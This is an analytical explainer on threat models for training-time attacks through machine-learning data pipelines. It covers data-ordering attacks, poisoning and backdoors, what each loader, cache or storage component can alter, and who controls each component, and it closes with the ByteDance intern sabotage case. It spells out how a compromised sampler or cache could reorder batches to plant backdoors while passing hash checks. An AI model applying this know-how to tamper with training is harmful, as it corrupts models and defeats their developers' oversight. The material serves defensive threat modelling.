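# Threat models for training-time attacks through the data pipeline

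## How training consumes data, and what a threat model states

The data pipeline is everything that handles stored training examples on their way to the gradient update, the small correction by which a machine-learning model learns. It includes the storage system, the cache, the sampler that picks the next example, the prefetcher that loads data in advance, and the augmentation code that crops or otherwise varies examples. A training-time attack interferes with a model during training rather than after it. The best-known attacks tamper with the data. Since 2021 researchers have also studied attackers who leave every stored example intact and control only which examples reach the model, and when. What such an attacker can do depends on how training uses data and on what the training method assumes about how the data arrives.

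### From examples to updates

A training example is one item of data, such as a photograph, usually paired with a label giving the correct answer. The model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters and written together as θ. The image classifier that won a well-known contest in 2012 had about 60 million parameters and took a few days to train on a few million labelled images, according to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a survey of training methods.

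The loss $L_i(\theta)$ measures how far the model's output on example *i* is from the right answer. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over the dataset. The gradient $\nabla L_i(\theta)$ has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small enough step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

The obvious procedure is to average the gradients of all the examples, which gives the full gradient, and then take one step. Every step then costs a reading of the whole dataset, and since large datasets contain a good deal of near-duplication, much of that reading is wasted. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) works from a small group of examples at a time, a batch:

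$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch } k} \nabla L_i(\theta_k)$$

Here *B* is the number of examples in the batch and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, so a dataset of *N* batches gives *N* updates per epoch. Engineers periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters (normally with the optimiser's internal state) from which they can resume training. Many runs use variants of the update rule, such as momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, so a batch also affects later steps. In all these variants, the dataset enters the calculation only through the batch, so someone who chooses the batch can control the direction of the step, within the range that the available examples allow.

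### Why the order has to be random

SGD replaces the full gradient with the gradient of one batch, and the standard justification is a short piece of probability. Divide the dataset into *N* equal batches, write $\hat L_i$ for the average loss on batch *i*, and let the sampler pick each batch with probability 1/*N*. Then the expected gradient of the chosen batch is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \hat L_{i_k}(\theta)\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \hat L_i(\theta) = \nabla \hat L(\theta),$$

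which is the full gradient. The individual steps are wrong in various directions, but on average they are right. The 1/*N* carries the whole argument. If the sampler picks batch *i* with some other probability $p_i$, the expectation becomes $\sum_i p_i \nabla \hat L_i(\theta)$. That is the gradient of a differently weighted loss, and SGD will work towards the minimum of that loss instead.

A single batch can be far from the average even when nobody has tampered with the sampler. The 2016 survey illustrates this with a model that has one parameter *w* and many examples, each with a bowl-shaped loss. The minima of these losses are evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the best overall value is *w* = 0. Far to the left of −1, every example pushes *w* to the right, and progress is quick. Near zero, some examples push *w* right and others push it left. If the bowls all have the same curvature and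 *w* is at 0.5, a quarter of the examples have minima above 0.5, and a step on any of these moves *w* away from 0.

The order of examples also matters. Suppose two examples have losses ½(*w* − 1)² and ½(*w* + 1)², so the best value of *w* is again 0, and training starts there with a learning rate of 0.5. The full gradient at 0 is zero, so a full-gradient step would leave *w* unchanged, but SGD moves it. If the example at +1 comes first, *w* goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25; in the opposite order, it ends the epoch at +0.25. If a fair coin toss sets the order before each epoch, these displacements cancel on average. If the +1 example comes first in every epoch, they never cancel, and the end-of-epoch value settles at −1/3, even though both examples are genuine and each appears exactly once per epoch. The bias shrinks with the learning rate (at 0.01 it is about −0.005), so this toy case shows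 that order has an effect, but not how large the effect is in a real network.

The proof above draws batches with replacement, so the same batch may come up twice before another comes up at all. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, describes the common practice of random reshuffling, which means drawing a fresh random permutation of the data at the start of each epoch and working through it once. This slightly breaks the simple argument. Every position in the permutation is still equally likely to hold any given batch, but the parameters at step *k* already reflect the batches used earlier in the epoch, and those can't come up again. After the first step, the expected gradient therefore no longer exactly equals the full gradient. Theory long lagged behind practice here, but Liu has now proved that random reshuffling does at least as well as sampling with replacement,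 for any reasonable learning rate and after any number of epochs, when the losses are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). The losses of deep networks are not convex, and the theorem requires a permutation drawn uniformly at random, so it doesn't cover an order that someone chose.

So the training method depends on a random choice made somewhere in the pipeline. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues observed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that this randomness is "rarely tested or enforced" in practice. Their paper introduced the threat model in which an attacker controls the delivery of genuine data.

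### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a written statement of whom a defence is meant to stop and under what conditions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one nobody can test the claim that the defence works. Its defenders can dismiss any failure as out of scope, and its critics can refute the claim by assuming an absurdly powerful attacker. The paper divides the description of the attacker into goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a data pipeline, it helps to split capabilities into access and budget, and to add a description of the defender.

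The goal is the harm the attacker wants, stated precisely enough that a test could show whether it happened. Knowledge covers what the attacker can learn about the model, the data and the defences. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) distinguishes between an attacker who can read a whole asset, one who can read part of it, one who can only infer its properties from side effects, and one who can only see when and how often the system uses it. Someone inside a storage service might be able to read every training example but know nothing about the model.

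Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defence should rely only on secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract. A secret seed for the shuffle (the starting value for its random number generator) might qualify, but a secret shuffling method would not.

Access is what the attacker can change, and where. Budget is how much the attacker can change or use, measured in examples, batches, epochs or computing power. The unit can matter as much as the amount. Earlier work on poisoning language models measured the budget as a percentage of the training text, whereas *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues for counting documents, because the number an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset. If the corpus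 is large, a threat model that limits the attacker to "less than 0.1 per cent of the corpus" could therefore still allow enough documents for a successful attack.

The last part of a threat model is what the defender trusts. Every defence relies on some components being honest, and it doesn't protect against an attack on one of them, however well the rest performs. For example, a team that verifies the checksums of its stored files usually trusts the software that reads and orders them, often without having written this down.

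Reports of attack results also need to state the threat model. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing success rates across different attacker capabilities and objectives. For example, a high rate for an attacker who can read the model is not directly comparable to a lower rate for an attacker who cannot.

### Integrity, availability and backdoors

Security engineers sort most attacker goals into a few categories, including availability attacks, which deny people the use of a system, and integrity attacks, which make the system do the wrong thing. Researchers apply these terms to training in different ways. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs as an availability attack, because it leaves the model useless. Shumailov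 and colleagues apply availability to the training procedure, so an availability attack slows the model's learning. They classify an attack that stops the model from learning its task, or makes it learn an extra one, as an integrity attack, and acknowledge that this differs from the rest of the field's usage.

The same damage can therefore carry either label. If a threat model lists only "availability attacks", it is unclear whether that includes attacks that let a model finish training on schedule but make it inaccurate. The threat model can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the harm as slower training, lower accuracy on all inputs, or wrong answers on inputs the attacker chooses.

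The last of these harms includes the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The standard example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), is a road-sign classifier that works normally except that it reads a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit. The model must misclassify inputs that carry the trigger, but it must also score well on the examples the customer holds back for checking, or the customer will reject it. A good score on an ordinary accuracy test is therefore no evidence against a backdoor. Besides influence over training, the attacker needs a way to present the trigger to the finished model.

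### Altered data and altered delivery

*BadNets* also set the pattern for the usual poisoning attacker. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who hands all of training to an outside company, and they let that company do anything, including changing the learning rate or batch size and even writing the parameters by hand. Such a company could have reordered the data too. They mainly used training-set poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples with chosen contents and labels. Later work kept the poisoned examples and usually dropped the other powers. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker contaminates a fraction of a public dataset and has no control over the victim's training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) goes further by fixing the data order in its threat model, so that each poisoned example replaces the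 original in the same batch. A guarantee proved under that assumption no longer holds if someone can change the batches.

Shumailov and colleagues describe an attacker who reorders batches or changes how examples are grouped into them, without adding or editing any data. In some variants, the attacker also serves certain genuine examples repeatedly and leaves others out. The attack code could be in the operating system that handles file requests, the disk that serves individual reads, the software that draws the random sample, the distributed storage manager, or the prefetching stage of the training pipeline.

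A whitebox attacker can read the model under training and compute its loss directly. A blackbox attacker cannot see the model. In the data-ordering work, the blackbox attacker also starts with no knowledge of the data, and instead relies on a surrogate model that it trains on the same batches as they pass through.

Set side by side, the two kinds of attacker differ in every part of the threat model except, possibly, the goal:

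| | Alters data (*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*) | Controls delivery (Shumailov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A backdoor | Slower training, lower accuracy or a backdoor |
| Knowledge | No access to the architecture or the model's internals | Whitebox or blackbox |
| Access | Can replace stored examples and their labels | Can run code in one component between storage and the gradient update |
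| Budget | A set fraction of the dataset | The number of batches or epochs disturbed, and computing power for a surrogate |
| What the defender can still rely on | The training procedure, including the shuffle | The contents of the stored dataset |

The last row matters most to a defender. Inspecting the dataset is a sensible response to poisoning, where the attacker can't control the shuffle. But when an attacker controls delivery, the dataset passes inspection because the attack is on the shuffle. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates these powers in the same way. Its order-only attacker may rearrange correctly labelled examples but not change them, while its poisoning attacker may add synthetic examples but must then let the learner shuffle all the data.

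The delivery attacker is hard to find in standard checklists. In the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, control of training data means inserting or modifying examples, which this attacker never does. The nearest entry is control of source code, which includes the random number generator as an example of something an attacker might modify. That entry fits a tampered sampler well but is a poor fit for a compromised disk. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list eight types of asset to protect, including the dataset, the model parameters and the training configuration. The order in which examples arrive is not a separate type, so an analyst using the list would have to think of it unprompted.

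## From disk to gradient: what control of each component allows

A component of the data pipeline can do up to five things to a training example: observe it, delay it, reorder it (change when the model receives it), replace it with another genuine example, or alter its contents. Shumailov and colleagues named five places where their attack code could run, and an attacker's powers differ greatly between them. For example, a sampler sets the entire order of the examples but cannot alter their contents. A disk can corrupt any file it holds but normally has no influence on which file comes next.

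ImageNet is a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In the standard layout, which Dryden, Böhringer and colleagues (2021) used for their experiments in *Clairvoyant Prefetching for Distributed Machine Learning I/O*, each class has its own directory, so the path to a photograph of a beagle is enough to identify its label.

### The storage layers

The disk receives requests for numbered blocks and returns their bytes. Malicious code in the disk can log these requests, delay replies or return the wrong bytes. It can't choose which photograph the loader asks for next. Sending replies out of order has no effect either, because the loader matches each reply to its request. To target particular photographs, the code must first work out which blocks belong to which file. If the training machine encrypts its files before storing them, the code can only watch the pattern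 of reads, slow them down or break them.

The file system works with names, so it has the beagle's label without opening the file. It can also return the contents of a different file. If the loader takes the label from the path it requested and the file system returns a photograph from the cat directory, the model trains on a cat labelled "beagle". This is ordinary label poisoning, even though both files are genuine, because the image and label are mismatched. An attacker who wants genuine pairs has to swap photographs within a class, or pick a dataset that stores each label in the same record as its image. Control of the training machine's operating system is more serious, because the operating system also controls the memory of the loader and the training program.

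Large training runs usually read from a distributed store, often many examples at a time. *MegaScale-Data* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which describes ByteDance's data-loading system for large models, reports that engineers commonly keep training data in Parquet, a file format that packs many examples into "row groups" of 512 MB to 1 GB. The storage manager then handles requests for parts of a large file. To replace one document, an attacker who controls the storage manager would have to parse the format and rebuild a valid row group. Swapping whole row groups is easier but much less precise, since each may hold many thousands of documents.

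### Inside the loader

The data loader is the software that turns stored examples into batches. PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* (2025), the documentation for a widely used framework's loader, describes how the work is divided between processes. The main process runs the sampler, which typically produces a random permutation of index numbers. The loader groups these into batches and sends each batch of indices to a worker process. The worker reads the files, decodes and augments the photographs, and collates them (stacks them into one batch). Finished batches wait in a prefetch queue until the training step takes them.

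The sampler handles only example indices, so it can reorder, repeat or omit examples without access to storage. It runs in the main process, which in an ordinary training script also holds the model. A few lines of malicious sampler code could therefore read the model, giving their author whitebox knowledge as well as full control over the order of examples.

A worker can alter or replace either the decoded photograph or its label. Alterations are hard to spot after augmentation because a cropped and brightened photograph no longer matches the stored file, so any comparison with the stored bytes has to happen before this stage. Workers usually have less access to the model than the sampler does. On Unix, however, PyTorch by default starts them as copies of the main process, so they may inherit a snapshot of its ordinary memory, though not parameters held on a GPU.

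An attacker who controls batch assembly can do little by rearranging examples within one batch. The update averages the gradients in the batch, so in most models the order of the examples changes the update only by rounding error. The attacker can do damage through ordering only if the assembly code holds several batches' worth of examples and regroups them.

By default, each PyTorch worker prepares two batches in advance, so with eight workers the prefetch queue has up to 16 in progress or waiting. Code in the queue could reorder those 16, or more if it has memory to store them. Normally the queue releases batches in the sampler's order, and a slow worker delays every batch behind its own. Setting `in_order` to `False` turns this rule off, which PyTorch's documentation warns can harm reproducibility and may skew the data that reaches the trainer. With the rule off, anyone who can slow down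 a worker can change the order of batches.

### Index, stream or precomputed order

How much power the storage side has depends mostly on how the loader asks for data.

In index-based loading, which PyTorch calls map-style, the loader requests each example by number, so malicious storage can attack only by returning the wrong bytes. The loader can detect this with a per-example hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. If it requests example 40,217, it must compare the hash of the returned bytes with the hash recorded for that number. If it checks only that the hash is on the list of valid hashes, storage can substitute any other genuine example. Neither check constrains a malicious sampler, because the bytes returned for a wrongly chosen index still match the hash recorded for that index.

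In stream-based loading, which PyTorch calls iterable-style, the loader requests the next example and accepts whichever one arrives. This suits data from a remote server or a live log, and storage where random reads are slow. The code that produces the stream fully controls the order, and PyTorch's samplers do not work with it because the examples have no index. Whoever feeds the stream can therefore reorder, repeat and omit examples, and every example will still have a valid fingerprint.

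A shuffle buffer restores some of the randomness. The loader fills a buffer with the first *K* examples, hands out one at random, and replaces it with the next example from the stream. Dryden and colleagues point out that tf.data, the loading library of Google's TensorFlow framework, typically shuffles within a limited buffer like this rather than over the whole dataset. An example can leave the buffer at most *K* − 1 places earlier than its position in the stream, and once inside it waits *K* draws on average. If a feeder sent ImageNet one class at a time through a buffer of 10,000 examples, with about 1,280 photographs per class, roughly 95 per cent of each batch would come from the latest two dozen of the 1,000 classes. The feeder therefore still controls the order of examples at scales larger than the buffer.

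Language-model training often uses a third arrangement, in which a program computes the order before training and saves it to disk. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source training framework, joins documents end to end and cuts them into fixed-length sequences. It saves three arrays: the order of the documents, the point where each sequence begins, and a shuffled list of the sequences. Later launches with the same settings can load these arrays instead of recomputing them.

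An attacker who can write to the shuffled list can set the order of the whole run. A different permutation produces batch reshuffling, and a list with duplicates produces batch replacement. For a trillion tokens (word fragments) in sequences of 4,096, the list has about 244 million entries. At four bytes each, they take up just under 1 GB, compared with 2 to 4 TB for the text. The loader still requests sequences by index and storage still returns the correct ones, so a fingerprint check on each sequence would pass. A list written before the run can't be adapted to the model's losses as training proceeds, so the attacker would have to rank the data in advance or rewrite the file when the run restarts. The defender can cover the entire order with a single hash of the index file.

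### Caches that serve what they have

Many loaders don't deliver examples in exactly the order they drew, because strict random order is slow, so a deviation isn't necessarily suspicious. Dryden and colleagues found that reading data took up to 85 per cent of the running time when they trained an image classifier on ImageNet at large scale. Ordinary caches help little when the dataset is much larger than the cache, because they keep recently used items, and random reshuffling doesn't repeat an example until the next epoch. Several research systems therefore change the order to suit the cache.

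*Quiver* (Kumar and Sivathanu, 2020) describes a shared cache for training jobs in the cloud. To fill a batch of 512, the loader looks up about ten times as many unused indices, takes whichever 512 the cache already holds, and returns to the others later in the epoch. The loader requests each item by its content hash, so a client that recomputed the hash would catch any false bytes, but the hash doesn't determine which of the roughly 5,120 candidates come first. An attacker who controls the cache could therefore choose the batch by reporting hits for 512 candidates and misses for the rest. False misses also occur in Quiver's normal operation. To measure how much a job benefits from caching, the cache manager has all servers refuse that job's lookups for a set period, such as 100 batches.

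Choosing one candidate in ten gives considerable influence. If the cache holds the whole dataset and the candidates' losses follow a bell curve, a first batch made of the tenth with the highest losses would have an average loss about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The average of a random batch of 512 typically differs from the mean by only about 0.04 standard deviations. The loader still marks each example as used, so the attacker can reshuffle examples among batches but cannot repeat them. A single compromised cache server would have less influence than a compromised cache manager, because Quiver divides the data among many servers and the manager can instruct all of them. Kumar and Sivathanu found that drawing batches from about a tenth of the data at a time did not reduce accuracy. They tested this with randomly composed subsets, so the result does not show that accuracy would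 be unaffected by subsets an attacker picks.

*iCache* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) goes further and lets the server make the substitution. The system sorts examples by importance, which it estimates from the model's loss on each one. If the loader requests a low-importance example that isn't in memory, the server returns a different low-importance example chosen at random. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and by at most 1.4 points on ImageNet. A defender who checked each reply against the hash of the requested example would get a false alarm whenever the server made a substitution. To avoid these alarms, the defender would have to accept any genuine example, and the check would then no longer constrain a data-ordering attacker.

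iCache's manager also receives information that a blackbox attacker would normally have to estimate. After each training iteration the host reads the real model's losses from the GPU and updates the importance scores, and the cache manager regularly collects the list of high-importance examples with their scores. Someone in control of the manager wouldn't need a surrogate to find the examples that the model finds hardest.

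*SHADE* (Khan, Yazdani and colleagues, 2023) describes a caching system whose sampler repeats high-loss examples within an epoch, partly because a cache works better when the same items keep coming up. The paper also reports that, under ordinary loss-based sampling on CIFAR-10, about 26 per cent of the examples came up more than once in an epoch, and in epoch 89 nearly 10 per cent came up three times or more. A monitor that treats repeats as a sign of attack would be useless here. An attacker who controlled SHADE's sampler could carry out batch replacement and would have access to the real model's losses. Falsifying the importance scores would achieve some of the same effect without control of the sampler. SHADE reshuffles its important examples when accuracy stagnates, to limit bias, but an attacker who controlled the sampler could remove that safeguard.

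The attacks bear this resemblance because Shumailov and colleagues took their orderings from research on arranging examples to help training, and used them to harm it. A pipeline that ranks examples by loss already has most of what an attacker would otherwise have to add.

### Prefetchers and data services

Some systems speed up training without changing the order of examples. NoPFS, the prefetcher of Dryden and colleagues, uses the shuffle's seed to compute the entire sequence of reads before training begins. Each worker then shares its sequence with all the others, so that every machine can fetch examples from the peers that will hold them. This sped up training by up to 5.4 times. An attacker who compromised a worker would have the complete schedule and time to plan an attack around it. The compromised worker could also return wrong bytes to its peers, but a per-example hash would catch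 the change because peers request examples by index.

A data loader that sets slow examples aside can let an attacker change the order of training data by delaying parts of it. Nouaji, Bitchebe and colleagues (2025) observed in *MinatoLoader* that one slow example can hold up a whole batch in PyTorch's standard loader. In one medical-imaging task, preparing a single scan took anywhere from 0.01 to 2.2 seconds. Their replacement loader sets a time limit for each example, moves any that exceed it to a background queue, and fills the current batch with faster ones. Training ran up to 7.5 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy. In the standard loader, an attacker who can only delay examples slows training but doesn't change their order. In a loader like this one, slowing the preparation of a chosen example moves it to a later batch, and if the time limit also covers reading the file,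 an attacker who controls the disk could do the same. The attacker can't move an example forward directly, but delaying the ones ahead of it has much the same effect.

Other systems move the work to separate machines. *tf.data service* (Audibert, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's version, a large-scale form of stream-based loading. A dispatcher assigns parts of the dataset to a pool of workers, and the training machines request finished batches from those workers over the network. A compromised worker can reorder, omit, repeat or alter anything in its share of the data. Concurrent jobs can share the output of the same workers, so one compromised worker could affect several models.

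Google's service also relaxes the rule that each example appears exactly once per epoch. Audibert and colleagues found that "at most once" is sufficient for most production jobs, with negligible effect on accuracy, because the datasets are huge and constantly updated. The relaxed rule simplifies recovery when a machine fails, but it also lets an attacker leave out chosen examples without causing an error. The accuracy finding concerns examples lost to failures and scheduling, and may not hold when an attacker chooses which examples to drop.

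ByteDance's MegaScale-Data separates choosing examples from handling them. Source Loaders read and decode the data, and Data Constructors assemble it into batches. A central Planner chooses examples from the Source Loaders' buffers and determines where they go, using only metadata such as index numbers, sources and sequence lengths. Engineers can set the mixture of sources for each training step and can make it depend on the model's loss during training. Zhao and colleagues tested the system on clusters of up to 4,096 GPUs and report up to 4.5 times the throughput of earlier loaders.

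An attacker who controlled the Planner could select and order examples for the whole cluster but could not change their text. The attacker would have only lengths and sources to go on, which are a poor guide to the loss on an individual document. An attacker who controlled a Source Loader could read and change everything in that source but could not set the overall mixture. The Planner also moves examples between GPUs to even out the workload. Within one global batch this is mostly harmless, because the update still averages over the same examples. A defender who wants to verify the order should therefore check which examples make up each global batch and ignore how they are divided among the GPUs.

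### What the attack code needs

An attacker needs more than access to a component. Shumailov and colleagues' blackbox attack must also store every example and train a surrogate model, which it does during the first epoch while letting the data through unchanged. From the second epoch on, it sorts all the stored examples by their loss on the surrogate and serves them in the chosen order. It keeps requesting real batches and discards them, so storage logs would show a normal random order while the model received a different one.

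The storage this takes depends on the component. For ImageNet, which occupies about 135 GB, a sampler needs only the index numbers, about 10 MB at eight bytes each, while code in a prefetch queue needs the examples themselves or a way to fetch them again. Some legitimate components have enough storage for the whole dataset. On one supercomputer, Dryden and colleagues gave each NoPFS process 300 GiB of solid-state storage, more than twice the size of ImageNet.

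The code must also be able to compute a loss, which requires decoded examples and their labels. This can be an obstacle with photographs, because a component may have the image without its label. In language-model training, the label is the next token, so anyone who can read the text also has the labels.

The extra computation depends on the size of the surrogate. By a common rule of thumb, training on an example takes about as much computation as three forward passes (runs of the model on that example). The attack therefore needs roughly four surrogate passes per example in each epoch, one for scoring and three for training. If a surrogate pass takes a hundredth of the computation of a pass through the target model, the attack adds a little over 1 per cent to the training computation. A training server can handle that, but a disk controller probably can't, so an attacker there would need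 to do the ranking elsewhere.

Backdoors take more computation. For each malicious batch, Shumailov and colleagues sampled 300 candidate batches and looked for one whose gradient resembled the gradient they wanted. Computing those 300 gradients one after another on similar hardware would fit into a 16-batch prefetch window only if each took less than about a nineteenth as long as a training step. Otherwise the attacker has to prepare batches further in advance or let training stall.

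Time limits the simpler attack too. If a training step takes a quarter of a second and the queue holds 16 batches, the attacker has four seconds before the GPU runs out of data. Scoring all of ImageNet in four seconds would require processing 320,000 images a second. The attacker could instead spread the work over the previous epoch and accept older scores, or rank only the examples in the queue, about 4,000 with batches of 256. A modest stall might also go unnoticed, since Nouaji and colleagues found that PyTorch's standard loader can leave GPUs idle up to 76 per cent of the time.

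The number of epochs is a bigger obstacle for the published attack. The reordering experiments of Shumailov and colleagues ran for 50 to 200 epochs, so the attacker could spend one epoch recording the data and still have many left for the attack. Large-model training typically passes through the data once, according to Zhao and colleagues, so the published attack would finish recording just as training ended. The attacker would need a copy of the data beforehand, or would have to work with only the examples in a buffer, which gives far less choice.

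### Capabilities by component

The table shows what each component can do in its normal position, assuming index-based loading unless noted otherwise. "Wrong bytes" means the component can replace an example only by returning the wrong data for a request, which a per-example hash exposes.

| Component | Observes | Delay | Reorder | Replace | Alter | Labels, formats and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
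| Disk | Block requests and stored bytes | Yes | No | Wrong bytes | Yes | Labels and formats only by reconstructing files; no model |
| File system | File names and contents | Yes | No | Wrong bytes | Yes | Labels if the path contains them; model only through the training machine's operating system |
| Distributed storage manager | Requests for files or parts of files | Yes | No | Wrong bytes | Yes | Labels and formats by parsing; no model |
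| Cache that returns exactly what the loader requests | Requests and contents | Yes | No | Wrong bytes | Yes | Labels if stored with the example; no model |
| Cache that substitutes examples | Requests and contents | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design: no in Quiver, yes in iCache | Yes, unless the client checks hashes | As above, plus the model's loss-based scores in iCache and SHADE |
| Sampler | Index numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes, by repeating and omitting | No | No labels or formats by default; often shares a process with the model |
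| Worker process, including augmentation | Decoded examples | Yes | Only if it holds several batches, or if `in_order` is off | Yes | Yes | Labels and formats; usually no model |
| Batch assembly | Examples in the current batch | Yes | Only if it holds several batches | Yes, from examples it has kept | Yes | Labels; usually no model |
| Prefetch queue | Finished batches | Yes | Yes, within the batches it holds | Yes, from batches it has kept | Yes | Labels; model if in the training process |
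| Stream feeder or remote data worker | Everything it sends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labels and formats; no model |
| Central planner | Metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes, from buffered examples | No | Lengths and sources; training loss if the mixture follows it |
| Precomputed index file, with write access | The planned order | No | Yes, for the whole run | Yes, by duplicating entries | No | None |

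## Who controls each component

A component's capabilities matter to a threat model only if someone hostile could control it. A principal is a person, team, company or software agent with authority over a component, and one principal often controls several. For example, if a cloud provider runs the storage, the cache and the machine that hosts the sampler, a threat model that treats these as three separate attackers, each with limited powers, understates what the provider could do.

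### Assigning the principals

Control over a component can come from writing its code, installing and configuring it, supplying the files and settings it reads, or administering the machine it runs on. The analyst needs to identify who does each. With PyTorch's standard sampler, for example, several parties can change the data order, though an organisation chart would probably show only one owner. The framework's maintainers wrote the code, a research colleague can swap in a custom version, anyone who can edit the run's settings can change the seed, and the machine's administrators can alter the program in memory.

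The table gives typical answers. A team should replace them with real names.

| Component | Who supplies the code or contents | Who can change it during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Hardware vendor | Data-centre staff or cloud provider |
| File system and operating system | Software vendor or open-source maintainers | Machine administrators |
| Distributed store or cache | Storage vendor or internal storage team | Storage team or cloud provider |
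| Sampler and batch assembly | Framework maintainers, a research colleague or an AI coding agent | Anyone who can edit the training code or its settings |
| Workers and augmentation | Framework maintainers, authors of image or text libraries, colleagues | Anyone who can edit the training code or its settings |
| Stream feeder | Outside data supplier or internal data team | The same supplier or team |
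| Precomputed index file | Whoever ran the preprocessing job | Anyone who can write to its directory |

Whoever controls a lower layer usually controls whatever runs on top of it. If the team rents its machines, the cloud provider therefore belongs in every row of the last column, including the rows for code the team wrote itself.

Principals also differ in how long their authority lasts. Framework maintainers can affect a run only through the versions the team installs. If the team pins the version and checks the package's hash, the maintainers can't react to anything that happens later. The same applies to a hardware vendor whose firmware the team doesn't update. A cloud provider can intervene at any point in the run. An outside data supplier that delivers finished files loses its influence once the team has recorded their hashes, but one that streams the data controls its order until training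 ends.

### A published list of roles

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers on machine learning might cooperate, defines eight roles that an attacker could occupy. A data owner contributes raw data, and a data provider turns it into training and test sets. A code provider supplies libraries and repositories, a model provider supplies an architecture or a pre-trained model, and a model trainer runs the training. A model owner receives the result, a service provider deploys it, and clients query it.

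The list is a useful start, but it is too coarse for the data pipeline. Its single code provider role covers PyTorch's maintainers, the author of a small GitHub repository and the colleague who wrote a custom sampler. None of the eight roles covers a hardware vendor or whoever runs the storage or the cache. The list also has no separate role for a cloud company that rents out the training machines, because the service provider comes in only after training.

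Duddu and colleagues exclude data-ordering attacks from their analysis. They describe them as a form of poisoning in which a data owner or data provider reorders the data during training. That description fits a supplier who streams the data, but not index-based loading, where the sampler reshuffles whatever the supplier delivered. It also doesn't cover attack code in the disk, the operating system or the prefetching stage.

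The scheme allows new roles, and the missing ones are worth adding. Besides the attacker's role and objective, it records what the attacker knows about the model and the data, how often the attacker can query the model, and whether the attack adapts to the model's outputs. It also separates an "honest-but-curious" attacker, who follows the prescribed procedure but exploits everything visible, from a malicious one, who departs from it. A malicious storage operator who feeds a stream would have full knowledge of the training data, no access to the model and no way to adapt the attack. In a system like iCache, which sends the model's losses to the cache manager, the same operator could adapt it. The entry therefore has to describe the particular system as well as the attacker's role.

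Duddu and colleagues give code providers as an example of attackers with no access to the training data. The person who writes the code usually has no access, but the code can read all of the data when it runs.

### Code from strangers and from agents

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which the attacker publishes a convenient training toolkit but never has access to the victim's machines. Code hidden in the toolkit copies training images into some of the model's parameters and stops training from overwriting them. If the victim later releases the model, the attacker can download it and extract the images almost without loss. At the default setting, the model's accuracy fell by about 0.2 per cent, too little for a user to notice.

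This attack steals data without changing its order, but a data-ordering attack could enter the pipeline the same way. Kim and colleagues list data loaders among the ordinary-looking modules where an attacker could hide code. The blackbox attack of Shumailov and colleagues needs no prior knowledge of the data, so an attacker could write the code in advance without ever learning who the victims are. If the code ran in the same process as the model, it could read the real losses.

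Kim and colleagues tested whether users would notice the attack by giving the toolkit to 30 final-year software students as starting code for a course project. The malicious code was in a helper file, inside a function that appeared to set the model's initial parameters. Five students tried to inspect the code, and one identified the problem, with help from a review tool based on a language model. The paper also reports 93.3 per cent, but describes it in one place as the share who failed to detect the attack and in another as the share who submitted the trained model, so the counts of five and one are safer to use.

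The study is weak evidence about professional teams. The students knew little about deep learning, their grades depended on the model's performance, and the code came with their coursework, which gave them a good reason to trust it. But the study does show that a successful training run and a normal accuracy score reassured people who had not read the code.

AI coding agents, which now write most of the code at some AI companies, are also principals. An agent that can change the training repository has the same authority over the sampler as an engineer with that permission. If it works through an engineer's account, its edits will appear in the change history as the engineer's, so a team that wants to know who controls its sampler should give each agent its own account. Agents can also help with review, as the one successful student found, but the review is not independent if the same model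 wrote the code.

### The ByteDance case

An insider does not need a disguised toolkit to tamper with training. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged model training at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Accounts of the case mix details the company confirmed, claims it disputed, and anonymous allegations.

ByteDance confirmed the sabotage in a statement on 19 October, reported by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. The company said that an intern had interfered with a model-training task in the commercial technology team where he worked, and that it had dismissed him in August and informed his school and industry partners.

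ByteDance called claims of more than 8,000 affected GPU cards and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). It also said the incident had not affected its online operations or other commercial projects. The company gave no figure of its own, so its denial does not establish how large the loss was.

The more dramatic claims come from anonymous posts. Fortune (2024) described posts that accused the intern of injecting code and altering parameters across a group of GPU machines, at a cost of up to $10 million. Other posts alleged that he had attended meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing. Yicai relayed a rumour that he had used malware connected with Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and code, because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources.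 That rumour put the losses in the tens of millions of dollars, and the estimates vary too widely to be good evidence of the real cost.

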